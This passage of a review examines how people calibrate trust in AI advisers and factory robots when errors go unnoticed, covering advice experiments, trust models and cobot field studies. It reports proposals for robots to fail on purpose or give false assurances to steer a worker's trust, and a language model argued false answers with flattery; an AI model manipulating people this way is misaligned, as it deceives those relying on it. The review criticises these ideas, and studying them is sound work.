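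Pescetelli and Yeung used a task with two possible answers, which is closer to inspection. Participants saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second, chose the one with more dots, and stated their confidence. One of four virtual advisers then gave an opinion, and participants could revise their answer. The software adjusted the difficulty so that each participant answered correctly about 70% of the time. Two advisers were right on 80% of trials and two on 60%. Half of the 46 participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual trials.

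People who got no feedback were still influenced more by the accurate advisers. By the agreement formula, an adviser with 80% accuracy would agree with these participants about 62% of the time and one with 60% accuracy about 54%. Over roughly 100 encounters with each adviser, that 8-point difference may have been enough to learn from. The advisers also expressed confidence, some only when they were right, and the participants picked up on that too. Pescetelli and Yeung detected no reliable difference between the groups with and without feedback, but with only 23 people in each, they could have missed a real one.

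In that experiment the advisers' errors were independent of the participants'. A second experiment, again with 46 people, separated accuracy from agreement, so that an accurate adviser could often disagree with the participant and an inaccurate one could often agree. Without feedback, people's ratings of competence followed agreement and showed no reliable effect of accuracy. Accurate advisers did have more influence on people's answers, but agreement had a larger effect. Feedback helped people recognise accuracy, but they still favoured whichever of two equally accurate advisers agreed with them more.

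A third experiment tested whether people weight agreement by their own confidence. All three advisers were right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant equally often overall. When participants had the right answer, one adviser agreed with them on 80% of the trials where they felt sure and 60% of those where they felt unsure. Another did the reverse, and the third agreed equally often in both cases. Without feedback, people gave the highest ratings to the adviser who agreed more when they felt sure. With feedback, they gave the highest ratings to the adviser who agreed more when they felt unsure, whose advice was therefore more informative.

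This is good evidence that confidence matters, but without feedback, the preferred adviser clearly beat only the one whose agreement did not depend on confidence. Its lead over the adviser with the reverse pattern could have been due to chance.

### Assistants that were always wrong

Jones and colleagues published the most direct recent test of what happens without feedback in November 2026. Students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them for up to five minutes each with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model since withdrawn. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, right or wrong. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer, on a question the student had felt especially unsure about. The researchers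 mainly measured how often students adopted the model's answer in this final conversation.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students never did. A third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random, because the first two had taken place at different times. It also changed the final question to the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, at 95% on average, so the assistant was always arguing for something false. Half of the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint that named the supposedly correct answer. The percentages below show how often the final attempt to persuade succeeded:

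| Experiment and form of advice | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, conversation | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third, conversation | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Third, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
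| Third, one-line hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |

With feedback, students relied much less on assistants that had been wrong, but without it, four false answers in a row had no detectable effect on how persuasive the assistant was. In the third experiment, the assistant that had always been wrong was slightly more persuasive than the one that had always been right, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Even with feedback, learning was incomplete. In the first experiment, students still accepted the answer of an assistant that had been wrong four times 61% of the time, compared with about 40% if they had been switching at random.

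Conversations persuaded people more often than hints did (42% versus 17% overall). A good record helped both, and on the main measure Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference in how much it helped each. Students seem to have learned mainly whether the source was right or wrong, as they might with any signal, and to have needed little rapport to do so. On a secondary measure, the change in confidence, a good record helped conversations more than hints, but the difference was only just significant.

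The students did resist some of the false arguments. In the second experiment's first four conversations, where students felt sure of their answers, the assistant that was always right persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, and the one that was always wrong persuaded 53%. Students also rated the always-right assistant as wrong less often. Yet on the final question they relied on it no more than on the always-wrong one. They could notice a bad argument and still trust the assistant too much to resist the next one.

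These students failed where Pescetelli and Yeung's participants had succeeded because the design had removed the agreement cue. For each student's first four conversations, the researchers chose two questions the student had answered confidently and correctly and two the student had answered confidently but wrongly. An assistant that was always right agreed with the student on two questions and disagreed on two, and so did one that was always wrong. This is the case in the bottom row of the agreement table, where the operator is right half the time and agreement stays at 50% however good the model is.

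The paper's title suggests a broader failure than the result establishes. The students could not have calibrated by counting agreements, even with perfect memories. The result shows that fluent explanations, despite all their opportunities for contradiction and error, were not a good enough substitute. Other features of the advice, such as flattery, may have made matters worse. Across the experiments, assistants were more likely to succeed in conversations where they flattered the person, but Jones and colleagues did not vary flattery at random, so they can't say it caused the success.

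A fourth experiment, in which everyone got feedback, casts doubt on how far research on human advisers applies to machines. In it, 263 people took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. When GPT-5 had been right every time, it won the final round 90% of the time, compared with 55% when it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. People may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, or the human advisers may have explained even correct answers too badly to get credit for them, since they often invented false facts to support true claims.

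Participants also trusted the AI from the start. They followed its advice in 83% of first-round disagreements, before it had a track record, compared with 50% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance on these assistants starts high and falls when people see errors. Without feedback, reliance may stay high.

### From advice tasks to the robot cell

No participant in these experiments worked beside a robot. How well the findings carry over to such work depends on which of the robot's decisions the worker is judging, because h strongly affects the formula's result.

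The heuristic should work well for a gesture model. A worker who raises a palm to make the robot wait knows what the gesture meant, so h is practically 100% and the rate of agreement is the model's accuracy. If the robot keeps moving, the worker knows it failed to respond, but not whether the model was at fault. Workers rarely need the heuristic for grasping, because they can see when the robot drops a part. Inspection is harder to judge, because the worker may be no better than the camera at spotting the defects.

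Suppose a worker could examine all 1,000 castings in a shift by eye, never mistook a sound one for a defective one, but spotted only half of the 20 defects, independently of the camera. This worker would be right about 990 castings out of 1,000, which sounds excellent. Now let the camera's detection rate fall from 90% to 50%:

| Per 1,000 castings | Camera detects 90% | Camera detects 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
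| Sound castings on which they disagree | 49 | 49 |
| Flagged defects that look sound to the worker | 9 | 5 |
| Passed defects that the worker spots | 1 | 5 |
| Total disagreements | 59 | 59 |

Agreement is 94.1% in both cases. The worker's 99% accuracy doesn't help, because nearly all of it comes from sound castings. On defective ones the worker is right half the time, which for this purpose is no better than guessing. Even a worker who spotted 75% of defects would see only four more disagreements per thousand castings after the camera got worse. An alert worker might notice that more defects were being passed, five a shift instead of one in this example, but only by examining the passed castings, and the line may move too fast for that.

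It also matters whether people judge before or after they see the model's answer. Lu and Yin, Fogliato and colleagues, Pescetelli and Yeung, and Jones and colleagues all had people commit to an answer before they saw any advice. On the line, a worker who picks up a passed casting already knows the camera's result. If the worker glances at the casting and agrees, that agreement is not independent and should count for little.

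*Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) comes closer to this situation. Its 175 adult participants identified similar-looking animals and judged which of two photographs showed the larger crowd, often with a real model's recommendation displayed beside the question. They followed wrong recommendations even on tasks they usually got right on their own. If factory workers do the same, their apparent agreement with a camera will partly reflect its influence on them. However, the animals and crowds were unfamiliar to participants, and an experienced casting inspector may be harder to sway.

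An experienced inspector's confident judgements are more accurate, which makes the heuristic more reliable, but a camera trained on experts' labels is more likely to share their blind spots. Lu and Yin caution that their results come from lay people doing one kind of task, with a possible bonus of one dollar, and may not hold for experts when more is at stake. The experiments were also short. Jones and colleagues' students had five conversations, while a worker sees the camera's decisions on thousands of parts a week, and trust could change over that time in ways a single session cannot show.

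Lu and Yin's participants judged a model by the dates they felt sure about, then applied that judgment to dates they were unsure about. The same risk seems likely to exist in the casting cell, whatever the workers' expertise. Workers can easily see whether the camera catches surface cracks, and they may assume that it finds hidden pores equally well. But a camera could be excellent at finding cracks and poor at finding pores, and workers would not learn this by agreeing with it about cracks.

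The size of the effects is harder to transfer. A pass light resembles the one-line hints more than the conversations, and without feedback, those hints led students to abandon fewer than one in five of the correct answers they were very confident about. A worker who can plainly see a crack may therefore be fairly unlikely to be misled by a mistaken pass. But Jones and colleagues did not test hints on questions people were unsure about, the closest match to judging a casting with no visible flaw. A robot that could defend its decisions in conversation might be more persuasive than a light, whether or not those decisions were right.

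Lu and Yin's second experiment suggests displaying the camera's accuracy so that workers stop relying on how often they agree with it. This made sense in Lu and Yin's task, where both answers were common and overall accuracy was informative. When defects are rare, overall accuracy could also be a poor guide, because a useless camera that passes everything scores higher than the casting camera.

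## How trust rises and falls over repeated work cycles

A worker in the casting cell goes through about 1,000 cycles a shift, and each one can raise or lower trust in the robot. Researchers have built mathematical models of this process, mainly so that a robot can estimate its partner's trust without interrupting the work for a questionnaire. The same models can be used to calculate the level trust eventually reaches when the worker never notices most of the failures.

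### Trust as a running tally

One of the simplest models treats trust as a tally of good and bad experiences. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a person's trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Two numbers set its shape: α, which grows with good experience, and β, which grows with bad experience. The inputs are the robot's record of successes and failures and an occasional trust rating from the person. The output is the average of the curve:

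trust = α / (α + β).

Each success adds a fixed amount, w_s, to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. The starting values and the two weights differ from person to person, so the model begins with values typical of earlier users and adjusts them whenever a new user gives a rating.

Suppose α is 8 and β is 2, so trust is 80%, and both weights are 1. A success raises trust to 82%, while a failure lowers it to 73%. The failure has a larger effect despite the equal weights because someone with high trust already expects success. If a failure weighs five times as much as a success, it lowers trust to 53%. Trust changes less as experience accumulates. With α at 80 and β at 20, the same failure lowers trust only from 80% to 76%.

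Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. An automatic detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable helped them, and they rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's trust, Guo and Yang trained the model on data from the other 38, then gave it that person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that. Its average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an older time-series model. For most people, the fitted model gave failures more weight than successes. The model did not fit some people, including a few whose trust swung widely and four who reported almost no trust throughout.

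### What silent errors do to the tally

If the robot's reliability, r, stays constant, trust in this model settles over many cycles at

r w_s / (r w_s + (1 − r) w_f).

With equal weights this is r, so trust ends up matching the robot's real performance. But the formula assumes that the person learns each result right after the task. Guo and Yang leave delayed results to future research.

The following calculation extends the formula to silent errors. It is an illustration, not a measurement of anyone's trust. Suppose the worker notices a failure with probability d and takes every unnoticed failure for a success. Noticed failures then make up a share (1 − r)d of all cycles, and with equal weights trust settles at

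1 − (1 − r)d.

If the robot is right 90% of the time and the worker notices one failure in five, trust settles at 98%, which is 8 points too high. If reliability then drops to 80%, the robot fails twice as often, but trust falls only to 96%, which is 16 points too high.

Even this small fall takes a long time, because the Beta model never discounts old experience. A worker with 10,000 cycles of experience before the change would still have trust of about 97.8% after 1,000 cycles at the lower reliability.

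Giving failures more weight seems to solve the problem. If each noticed failure counts as much as five successes, trust settles at about 91% when the robot is 90% reliable and at 83% when it is 80% reliable. This close match is an accident. The worker notices one failure in five and counts it five times, so the two distortions roughly cancel out. In general they have no reason to. The weight depends on how strongly the worker reacts to a bad experience, while the share of failures noticed depends on the type of failure, the lighting and the pace of the line. The same worker would judge other systems very differently, even if all of them were 90% reliable:

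| Share of failures noticed | Trust with equal weights | Trust if a noticed failure counts five times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 90% | 64% |
| 50% | 95% | 79% |
| 20% | 98% | 91% |
| 5% | 99.5% | 98% |

A worker who counts each failure five times would therefore put a gripper's reliability at 64%, because everyone sees a dropped casting. The same worker would put an inspection model's reliability at 98% if only one in twenty of its errors were discovered. The worker would be most suspicious of the component whose failures are easiest to notice.

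Missing feedback distorts the tally here because a silent failure looks exactly like a success. If the worker instead learned the results of a random fifth of all cycles and ignored the rest, trust with equal weights would still settle at 90%, only more slowly.

The worker using the casting camera counts its 49 false alarms per shift as failures and assumes the other 951 decisions are successes. With equal weights, trust settles at 95.1%, very close to the camera's true accuracy of 94.9%. If the detection rate falls from 90% to 50%, the worker's counts stay the same, so trust does not change, even though misses rise from 2 to 10 per shift.

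Colleagues could correct an operator's tally of the robot's successes and failures, or reinforce its errors. *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to teams in which people tell each other how much they trust a robot, and each person compares a colleague's level of trust with their own. The model assumes that these reports are truthful. But a colleague on the next shift sees the same false alarms and overlooks the same pores, so even an honest report would repeat the same mistake. Someone who runs the leak test further down the line would have more information to add.

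### Estimating trust from behaviour

Another way to estimate trust is to watch what the person does. Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek did this in their 2015 conference paper *OPTIMo* (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model), and Xu (2016) describes the approach in more detail in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*. In their task, a simulated drone followed a boundary such as a coastline or a highway, and a human supervisor could take over the steering at any time.

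The software divides the interaction into windows of a few seconds. In each window it records how often the drone failed to find a boundary, whether the supervisor took over, and whether there was another reason to take over, such as a new target. Supervisors can also press a button to report that their trust has grown, shrunk or stayed the same, and they occasionally rate it on a scale.

The model treats trust as a hidden quantity. It predicts the current level from the previous one and the drone's performance, then revises the prediction using the supervisor's behaviour and reports. A takeover raises the estimated probability of low trust, unless the target has just changed. For each window, the model outputs a probability distribution over trust levels, which also shows how uncertain the estimate is.

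Xu trained a separate version of the model for each of 21 robotics researchers, who completed ten sessions of about a minute. The trained versions predicted people's trust ratings more accurately than several earlier models. Guo and Yang later found the model less accurate than their own, with an average error of 0.139, nearly twice theirs. However, the models they compared normally use different variables, so they had adapted this one to use the robot's performance history and leave out behaviour such as takeovers, its most distinctive input.

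In Xu's data, people who took over from the drone more often gave clearly lower trust ratings, while the link between ratings and the drone's recorded failures was weak and not statistically significant. This may be because the software recorded a failure only when it found no boundary. If the drone followed the wrong line without interruption, the software would have recorded no failure, but a supervisor could see the error and take over.

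Neither measure would detect a silent error in the casting cell, because the camera records no failure when it misses a pore and the worker has no reason to step in. The model could also rate a rushed worker as trusting. Behaviour was an incomplete guide to trust even in Xu's study, where supervisors who repeated the same scenarios took over about as often as before but gave noticeably different trust ratings.

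*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) addresses part of this problem by modelling the supervisor's engagement as well as trust. Participants tracked a moving target while supervising a mobile robot arm that collected objects, and they could let the robot continue or interrupt it. Their situation is closer to that of a worker who is assembling a product and cannot watch the robot all the time.

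### Robots that plan around trust

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used estimates of trust to choose the robot's actions. In their task, a person and a robot clear three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for an object, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and takes the object. The team scores points as follows:

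| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method is a partially observable Markov decision process, a way of planning a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The method chooses the robot's next action based on the objects left on the table, the outcome of each attempt and whether the person stepped in.

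Chen and colleagues first collected data from 222 people online, who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to step in and rated their trust after each object. From these data they learned a rule for how trust changes:

new trust = a × old trust + b + random variation.

The numbers a and b depend on the outcome, such as a cleared can or a dropped glass. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell further when it had been higher. When people stepped in, their trust stayed the same or dropped slightly. A person who takes the glass away never finds out whether the robot would have cleared it safely, so distrust can last even when the robot is more reliable than the person believes.

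The researchers also modelled how trust affects the choice to step in. In their model, trust determines how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed with an object, and the person then weighs the points at stake. Someone who gives the robot a 90% chance with the glass lets it continue about 86% of the time, but only 5% of the time at a 50% chance. Dropping a bottle loses no points, so at a 50% chance the person lets the robot continue 62% of the time. The model fitted people's choices only slightly better than one that ignored trust, even though it had more adjustable parameters.

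The planner combines the two rules. It keeps a running estimate of trust and picks the action with the best expected total score, accounting for how that action will affect what the person does later. The robot cleared the bottles first and left the glass until last. The comparison robot ignored trust and started with the glass because it was worth the most.

Chen and colleagues tested both robots with 201 people online and 20 in a laboratory. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored higher. Online, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In the laboratory, the reductions were 100% and 71%, though only ten people worked with each robot. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the benefit came from the robot reaching for the risky objects at a better moment.

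Because the robot never failed in these tests, every intervention was a mistake and more reliance was always better. If a robot handled bottles well but glasses badly, the same order of work could build trust just before that trust did harm. Chen and colleagues calculated, without testing participants, the best plan for a robot with a 90% chance of dropping the glass. The robot should reach for the glass first, while trust was still low and the person was likely to step in. When they also allowed deliberate failures and made the bottles worth less, the robot began with the can to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, the robot failed with the bottles on purpose so that the person would step in for the glass.

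The plan depends on the robot's failure rate for each object. Engineers can measure that rate by counting dropped glasses. For an inspection model whose misses stay hidden, they would have to guess the rate, and an optimistic guess would make the robot encourage more trust than its performance justifies.

### Failures in plain view

*Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* (Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch, 2021) compared how trust builds and dissipates in a task that resembles factory work. The 32 participants wore mixed-reality headsets and dismantled electric-car batteries with a virtual cobot. They placed each of five batteries within the cobot's reach for it to loosen the screws. Each new battery had more rusty screws. The cobot loosened every screw in one run, but in the other it failed on the rusty ones, usually by getting stuck, and with the last battery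 it missed the screws and caused a virtual explosion.

On a scale from 1 to 7, trust rose from 5.2 to 6.0 in the reliable run and fell from 5.9 to 2.7 in the unreliable one. An explosion in the unreliable run accounts for much of the fall, but trust was already declining. Between the first and fourth batteries, before the explosion, it fell by 1.5 points in the unreliable run and rose by 0.6 in the reliable one. Alhaji and colleagues conclude that trust falls about twice as fast as it builds.

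The design may exaggerate the difference. Ratings started above 5, which left less than two points of room to rise and more than four to fall. In the Beta model, a failure also moves high trust further than a success does, even when both have equal weight. The weights that Guo and Yang fitted are therefore better evidence than these ratings that most people count failures more heavily.

Repeated failures might damage trust less if they are all of the same kind, because people can blame a single fault and learn to expect it. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, tested this with 54 people who each assembled six puzzles with a real robot. The robot failed during the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. Each time, it either froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it were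 holding a piece. Eighteen people saw the same failure three times, and the other 36 saw each failure once.

Average trust was 6.7 out of 7 after the first, faultless puzzle and 5.7 after the first failure. From then on, trust did not differ significantly between people who saw repeated failures and those who saw varied ones. The two groups differed significantly only in how intelligent they thought the robot was. After the second failure, people who had seen a new kind of failure rated the robot less intelligent, but this difference had disappeared by the third. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that repeated failures reduced both trust and perceived intelligence less than varied ones did. With only six people for each type of repeated failure, the study could have missed a moderate effect on trust.

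The type of failure mattered more. Participants considered the misplaced piece and the empty gripper about equally severe, and both worse than freezing. The severity of the previous failure also affected trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that a severe failure is especially damaging after a mild one, but that combination had no statistically significant effect. A misplaced piece also made some people doubt themselves. One participant said, "it made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong."

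Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, measured people's opinions with money. In an online study, 326 people watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the trash. Before each video they bet $2 either on the robot or on the toss of a coin, and said how confident they were. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5, for complete confidence in the coin, to 5, for complete confidence in the robot. The average changes after one failure were:

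| What the robot did | Change in score |
| --- | --- |
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.4 |
| Froze and never finished | −2.5 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug instead | −1.7 |
| Threw away a stapler instead | −0.7 |
| Threw away a reusable thermos instead | +0.2 |

Each figure comes from about 30 people and is uncertain by more than a point either way. After correction for multiple tests, the difference between the types of failure fell just short of the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

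The failure in the thermos video was close to a silent error, since 42% of the people who saw it said that the robot had succeeded, although the bottle was still standing on the table. The study then showed everyone their remaining money, so those who had bet on the robot could work out that it had failed, whereas a worker who fits a porous casting gets no such hint. The robot's average score did not fall even after people saw their remaining money.

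Freezing greatly reduced trust in Violette and colleagues' study but not in the puzzle study, probably because the puzzle robot finished its move after the pause, while the robot in the video gave up. When Violette and colleagues showed other participants a robot that froze and then completed the task, its score rose by 1.6, about as much as after a video with no failure. People seem to judge a robot mainly by whether it appears to finish the job. In the casting cell, a robot may therefore lose little trust if it drops a casting and picks it up again, and will probably lose none if it smoothly delivers a defective one.

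### How trust recovers

Success alone can restore much of the trust that a failure destroys. After the first video, Violette and colleagues showed all participants two more in which the robot succeeded. By then 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5, though it had given no apology or explanation. One wrote that "the error from the first attempt has been resolved", though the participant had seen only that the robot succeeded twice. Participants who had seen an uncorrected failure were still slightly less confident, averaging 3.9 compared with 4.6 for the rest. These scores are a poor measure of fine calibration, because anyone who thinks the robot succeeds more than half the time should bet on it, whether they expect it to succeed 60% or 99% of the time.

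In the Beta model, the order of events doesn't affect the final level of trust, so a failure followed by two successes has the same effect as two successes followed by a failure. Chen and colleagues, however, cite experiments by Desai and others in which early failures led to far lower trust than late ones. The quick recovery in the betting study suggests that recent events also have more influence than a simple tally would give them. A worker's last few cycles may therefore affect trust more than thousands of earlier ones, at least when those last few include a visible event.

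Robots can also try to repair trust by what they do or say after a failure. Tabatabaei and colleagues compared three responses, in which the robot carried on as if nothing had happened, said something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary, or named the error, apologised and, where possible, corrected it. After a misplaced piece or a failed grasp, people trusted the robot more if it acknowledged the error in either way than if it said nothing, and the two kinds of acknowledgement did not differ significantly. When the robot froze, acknowledgement made no difference, perhaps because there was nothing left to fix.

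In a review of earlier research, Tabatabaei and colleagues list explanations, apologies and promises to improve as the most effective spoken ways to repair trust. But in a study by Nesset and others, a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. Lane and others found that robots restored trust better when they corrected their own mistakes without asking permission than when they waited for approval or did nothing.

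Most of this research counts a rise in trust as a success, but the rise improves calibration only if trust had fallen below the robot's actual reliability. An apology does not make a gripper more reliable, so if a robot drops one casting in ten, a worker whose trust has correctly settled at 90% should not change it after the robot apologizes. Spoken repair also requires the robot to detect its own failure, so it cannot help after an error the robot misses.

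Trust can grow even when performance stays the same. The same review describes a study by Alzahrani and others in which people's trust in a robot rose over several sessions although its error rate stayed constant. In another, by Kahr and others, logistics professionals came to trust an imperfect planning system more as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small adjustments. That growth may have been justified, since a system is more useful to someone who knows where it goes wrong, but workers can learn this only from errors they can see.

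Warning people before a failure could do more for calibration than apologizing afterwards. In a later phase of Alhaji and colleagues' experiment, the virtual cobot said "I can" or "I cannot" before it tried a rusty screw. Among the 16 people whose cobot always failed on these screws, trust ended at 4.9 with correct warnings, compared with 3.3 in an earlier run in which the cobot said nothing. Trust also ended higher with misleading assurances, at 4.2, than in the silent run, though that increase could be due to chance. Some of the benefit of correct warnings may therefore come from having seen the failures before. When the cobot always succeeded, correct assurances did not raise trust, and false warnings lowered it from 5.8 to 4.5.

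Alhaji and colleagues suggest that a robot could deliberately give incorrect feedback to reduce excessive trust, much as the robot in Chen and colleagues' calculations fails with bottles on purpose. Either method might make a person more cautious for a while, but both give false evidence about what the robot can do. A worker who had heard "I cannot" before several successful attempts would have good reason to ignore the next warning, even if it were correct.

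## What operators do beside real robots

A worker standing next to a moving robot arm can trust it in two ways. Physical-safety trust is the belief that the robot will not hurt anyone. Decision trust is the belief that its decisions are right, for instance that a casting it has passed is sound. In the casting cell, the worker has far more evidence about safety than about decisions, because the arm visibly slows or stops near people many times a shift, while the pores that the camera misses stay hidden. Videos and simulations put nobody at risk, so researchers can learn little from them about physical-safety trust or how it affects decision trust. Studying these requires real robots, and few researchers have recorded what people do beside them.

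### Working through a failure

In *How to achieve human-centered automation*, Legler and Bullinger (2025) had 48 people assemble parts in a model factory with a KUKA KR 180, a heavy industrial robot. In each cycle, which took about a minute, the robot fetched a front axle carrier, a large car component, and held it out. The participant waited in a marked safety zone until the robot stopped, then walked up and adjusted the part to a comfortable height by moving an open palm up or down. The participant then attached eight fastening tapes and stepped back.

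Half the participants had a status display. Lights on the robot were white when it moved by itself, green when it was ready to collaborate, and orange when something failed. A screen on the wall showed a countdown, the robot's current and future positions, and a written explanation of any failure. For the other 24 people, the lights and the screen stayed off.

After at least ten practice cycles, each participant completed four scenarios of five cycles each, in random order. Two scenarios included failures in the first and third cycles. In one scenario with failures and one without, new parts joined the queue sooner to create time pressure. During a failure, the arm moved jerkily in the opposite direction to the participant's palm for about ten seconds and ended up too high for the participant to reach all the tapes. The gesture control then worked normally. The researchers had told participants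 to stop and return to the safety zone if they noticed anything abnormal. They had also told them that faster work would earn more money, although pay did not depend on speed.

Legler and Bullinger used timing to judge whether someone had disregarded a failure. The failure lasted ten seconds, and even very quick height adjustments took half a second in cycles without failures, so anyone who waited for the failure to end and then set the height should have needed at least 10.5 seconds. They subtracted two seconds because they could not time the failures exactly, and counted a failure as disregarded if the person began assembly less than 8.5 seconds after collaboration mode started. Such a person had begun attaching tapes while the arm was still moving, which the instructions forbade.

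| | No display | Status display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust after practice, out of 7 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Median time on gesture control when it failed | 9.6 seconds | 12.8 seconds |
| Failures disregarded in the first cycle | 47% | 5% |
| Failures disregarded in the third cycle | 42% | 3% |

The data fit a difference between the groups about 14,000 times better than no difference. The result also held without the two-second allowance.

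Many people without the display seem to have noticed the failures anyway and carried on working. Participants rated their mood every ten seconds, and Legler and Bullinger looked at when it fell most sharply in each cycle. In failure cycles without time pressure, the sharpest fall came during gesture control 54% of the time in the group without the display and 59% of the time in the group with it. In the other cycles of the same scenario, the figures were 0% and 8%.

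Legler and Bullinger's main explanation is overtrust, but they also accept that people may have judged the failure harmless. That judgement would have been correct, because the arm moved at no more than 250 millimetres per second and the researchers had chosen a failure that could not injure anyone. People who believed that working faster would earn them money had a reason to start on the tapes they could already reach. They could have thought the gesture control was useless and still felt safe. The questionnaire produced a single score for trust in the robot, so it can't separate confidence in the gesture control from feeling safe near the arm.

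### What the status display changed

Without the display, average trust stayed high in every scenario, even when the gesture control failed in two cycles out of five. With the display, trust was lower when something failed, averaging 3.7 in the scenario with failures and no time pressure. The display did not raise trust when everything worked, although Legler and Bullinger had predicted that it would raise trust by making the robot more predictable. A statistical model in which failures damaged trust more in the display group fitted the data about 12 times better than one in which they damaged it equally in both groups. Time pressure had no detectable effect on trust or on how often people disregarded failures, perhaps because participants did not report feeling more hurried.

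The researchers also tested whether the display made people more careful by lowering their trust (mediation). In the scenario with failures and time pressure, the confidence interval for this indirect effect ran from −0.554 to −0.014, which only just excludes zero. Without time pressure it ran from −0.555 to 0.274, so the analysis did not establish an indirect effect. The display's direct effect on behaviour was strong in both scenarios.

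Even the positive result does not show that lower trust caused the caution. Participants rated their trust after each scenario, when they had already heeded or ignored the failures. Someone who ignored a failure and came to no harm may have kept trusting the robot for that reason. In the group without the display, the correlation between trust and disregarding failures was 0.28, which is weak and not statistically significant with 24 people. Trust correlated more strongly with people's intention to use such a robot (0.58). The simplest explanation for the display's success is that an orange light and a written warning made people wait, whatever they thought of the robot.

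The experiment has two important limits as evidence about missing performance feedback. First, the display showed the robot's state and its failures, but not how often the gesture recognition was right. Second, no model was actually recognizing the gestures. A real recognition system existed, but it sometimes failed unpredictably, for example because of reflected light. To give everyone the same experience, experimenters watched each participant's palm and controlled the arm manually, without the participants knowing.

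The experimenters could announce every failure because they had caused it. A real gesture model that mistakes a raised palm for a reach usually gives no signal that it was wrong. The study is good evidence for warning people about failures that a system can detect, but it offers no solution for the casting camera, which would show a green light for a casting with a hidden pore. Legler and Bullinger also suggest staging harmless failures to keep workers attentive, but this training needs separate evidence.

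### A robot in a glass factory

Barker and Jewitt (2021), in *Filtering Touch*, describe how workers in a British glass factory got used to a cobot that swabs, or brushes oil onto, the hot moulds that shape molten glass into bottles. The work is smoky, and a swabbing stick that gets stuck can burst into flames. The cobot usually swabbed one side of a mould while an operator swabbed the other. Barker and Jewitt do not describe the cobot as using machine learning, so the operators had to judge the quality of its swabbing rather than its machine-learning performance.

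Operators hesitated at first to step into the robot's path, but their fear of contact faded quickly. One said he soon stopped thinking about collisions. He contrasted the robot with the moulding machines, which would keep closing on a trapped hand, and called robots "much more advanced and aware of you". But operators had also stopped fearing the moulding machines. Another operator, who had found them daunting at first, said that after years of working with them "I just look at it". Fear can evidently fade through familiarity alone, even beside a dangerous machine, so a relaxed operator is weak evidence that a robot is safe.

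Trust in the quality of the robot's work took longer to form, partly because, as one operator explained, "at the end of the day you are responsible". If the robot swabbed badly and someone found defects further down the line, the operator would get the blame. Operators therefore had to decide when to swab by hand as well. One line specialist took a while to realise that the robot was making him look good. The share of acceptable bottles on his job had risen from about 85% to 90%, and he came to "love" the machine.

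That share is a form of performance feedback, though it arrives late and depends on much besides swabbing. One worker's recollection can't prove that the robot caused the improvement. Still, the operators had far more evidence than the worker in the casting cell. They could compare bottle figures from before and after the robot arrived, and they felt finished bottles to check their shape. With only the risk of blame, they would have had a reason to check the robot's work but would not have known where checking was worthwhile.

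Barker and Jewitt's field researcher spent only one week at the factory and one at a waste-sorting centre, and recorded eight interviews across the two, so the accounts of how quickly trust formed rely on memory rather than measurement. The waste centre did use a robot with machine learning, which picked recyclable items from a conveyor by sight, but it worked largely apart from the human pickers. Managers had found it uneconomical to place anyone after the robot on the line, so no picker routinely saw what it had missed.

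### Fewer checks when nothing goes wrong

People can come to trust a robot after very little use. In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, average trust in a wearable grasping device rose from 69% before participants put it on to 86% after they first used it, and every participant's score increased. High trust can lead to complacency, a lapse in monitoring. Hopko and colleagues report that operators tend to give a cobot more tasks and supervise it less as their trust in it grows.

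Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, simulated this process over four imaginary weeks. They asked 110 people, mainly students and graduates, to imagine going on safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, participants chose between a jungle trip and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the feeding and call for help if it had failed. A video then showed the jungle, or the drive followed by the feeding result. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth.

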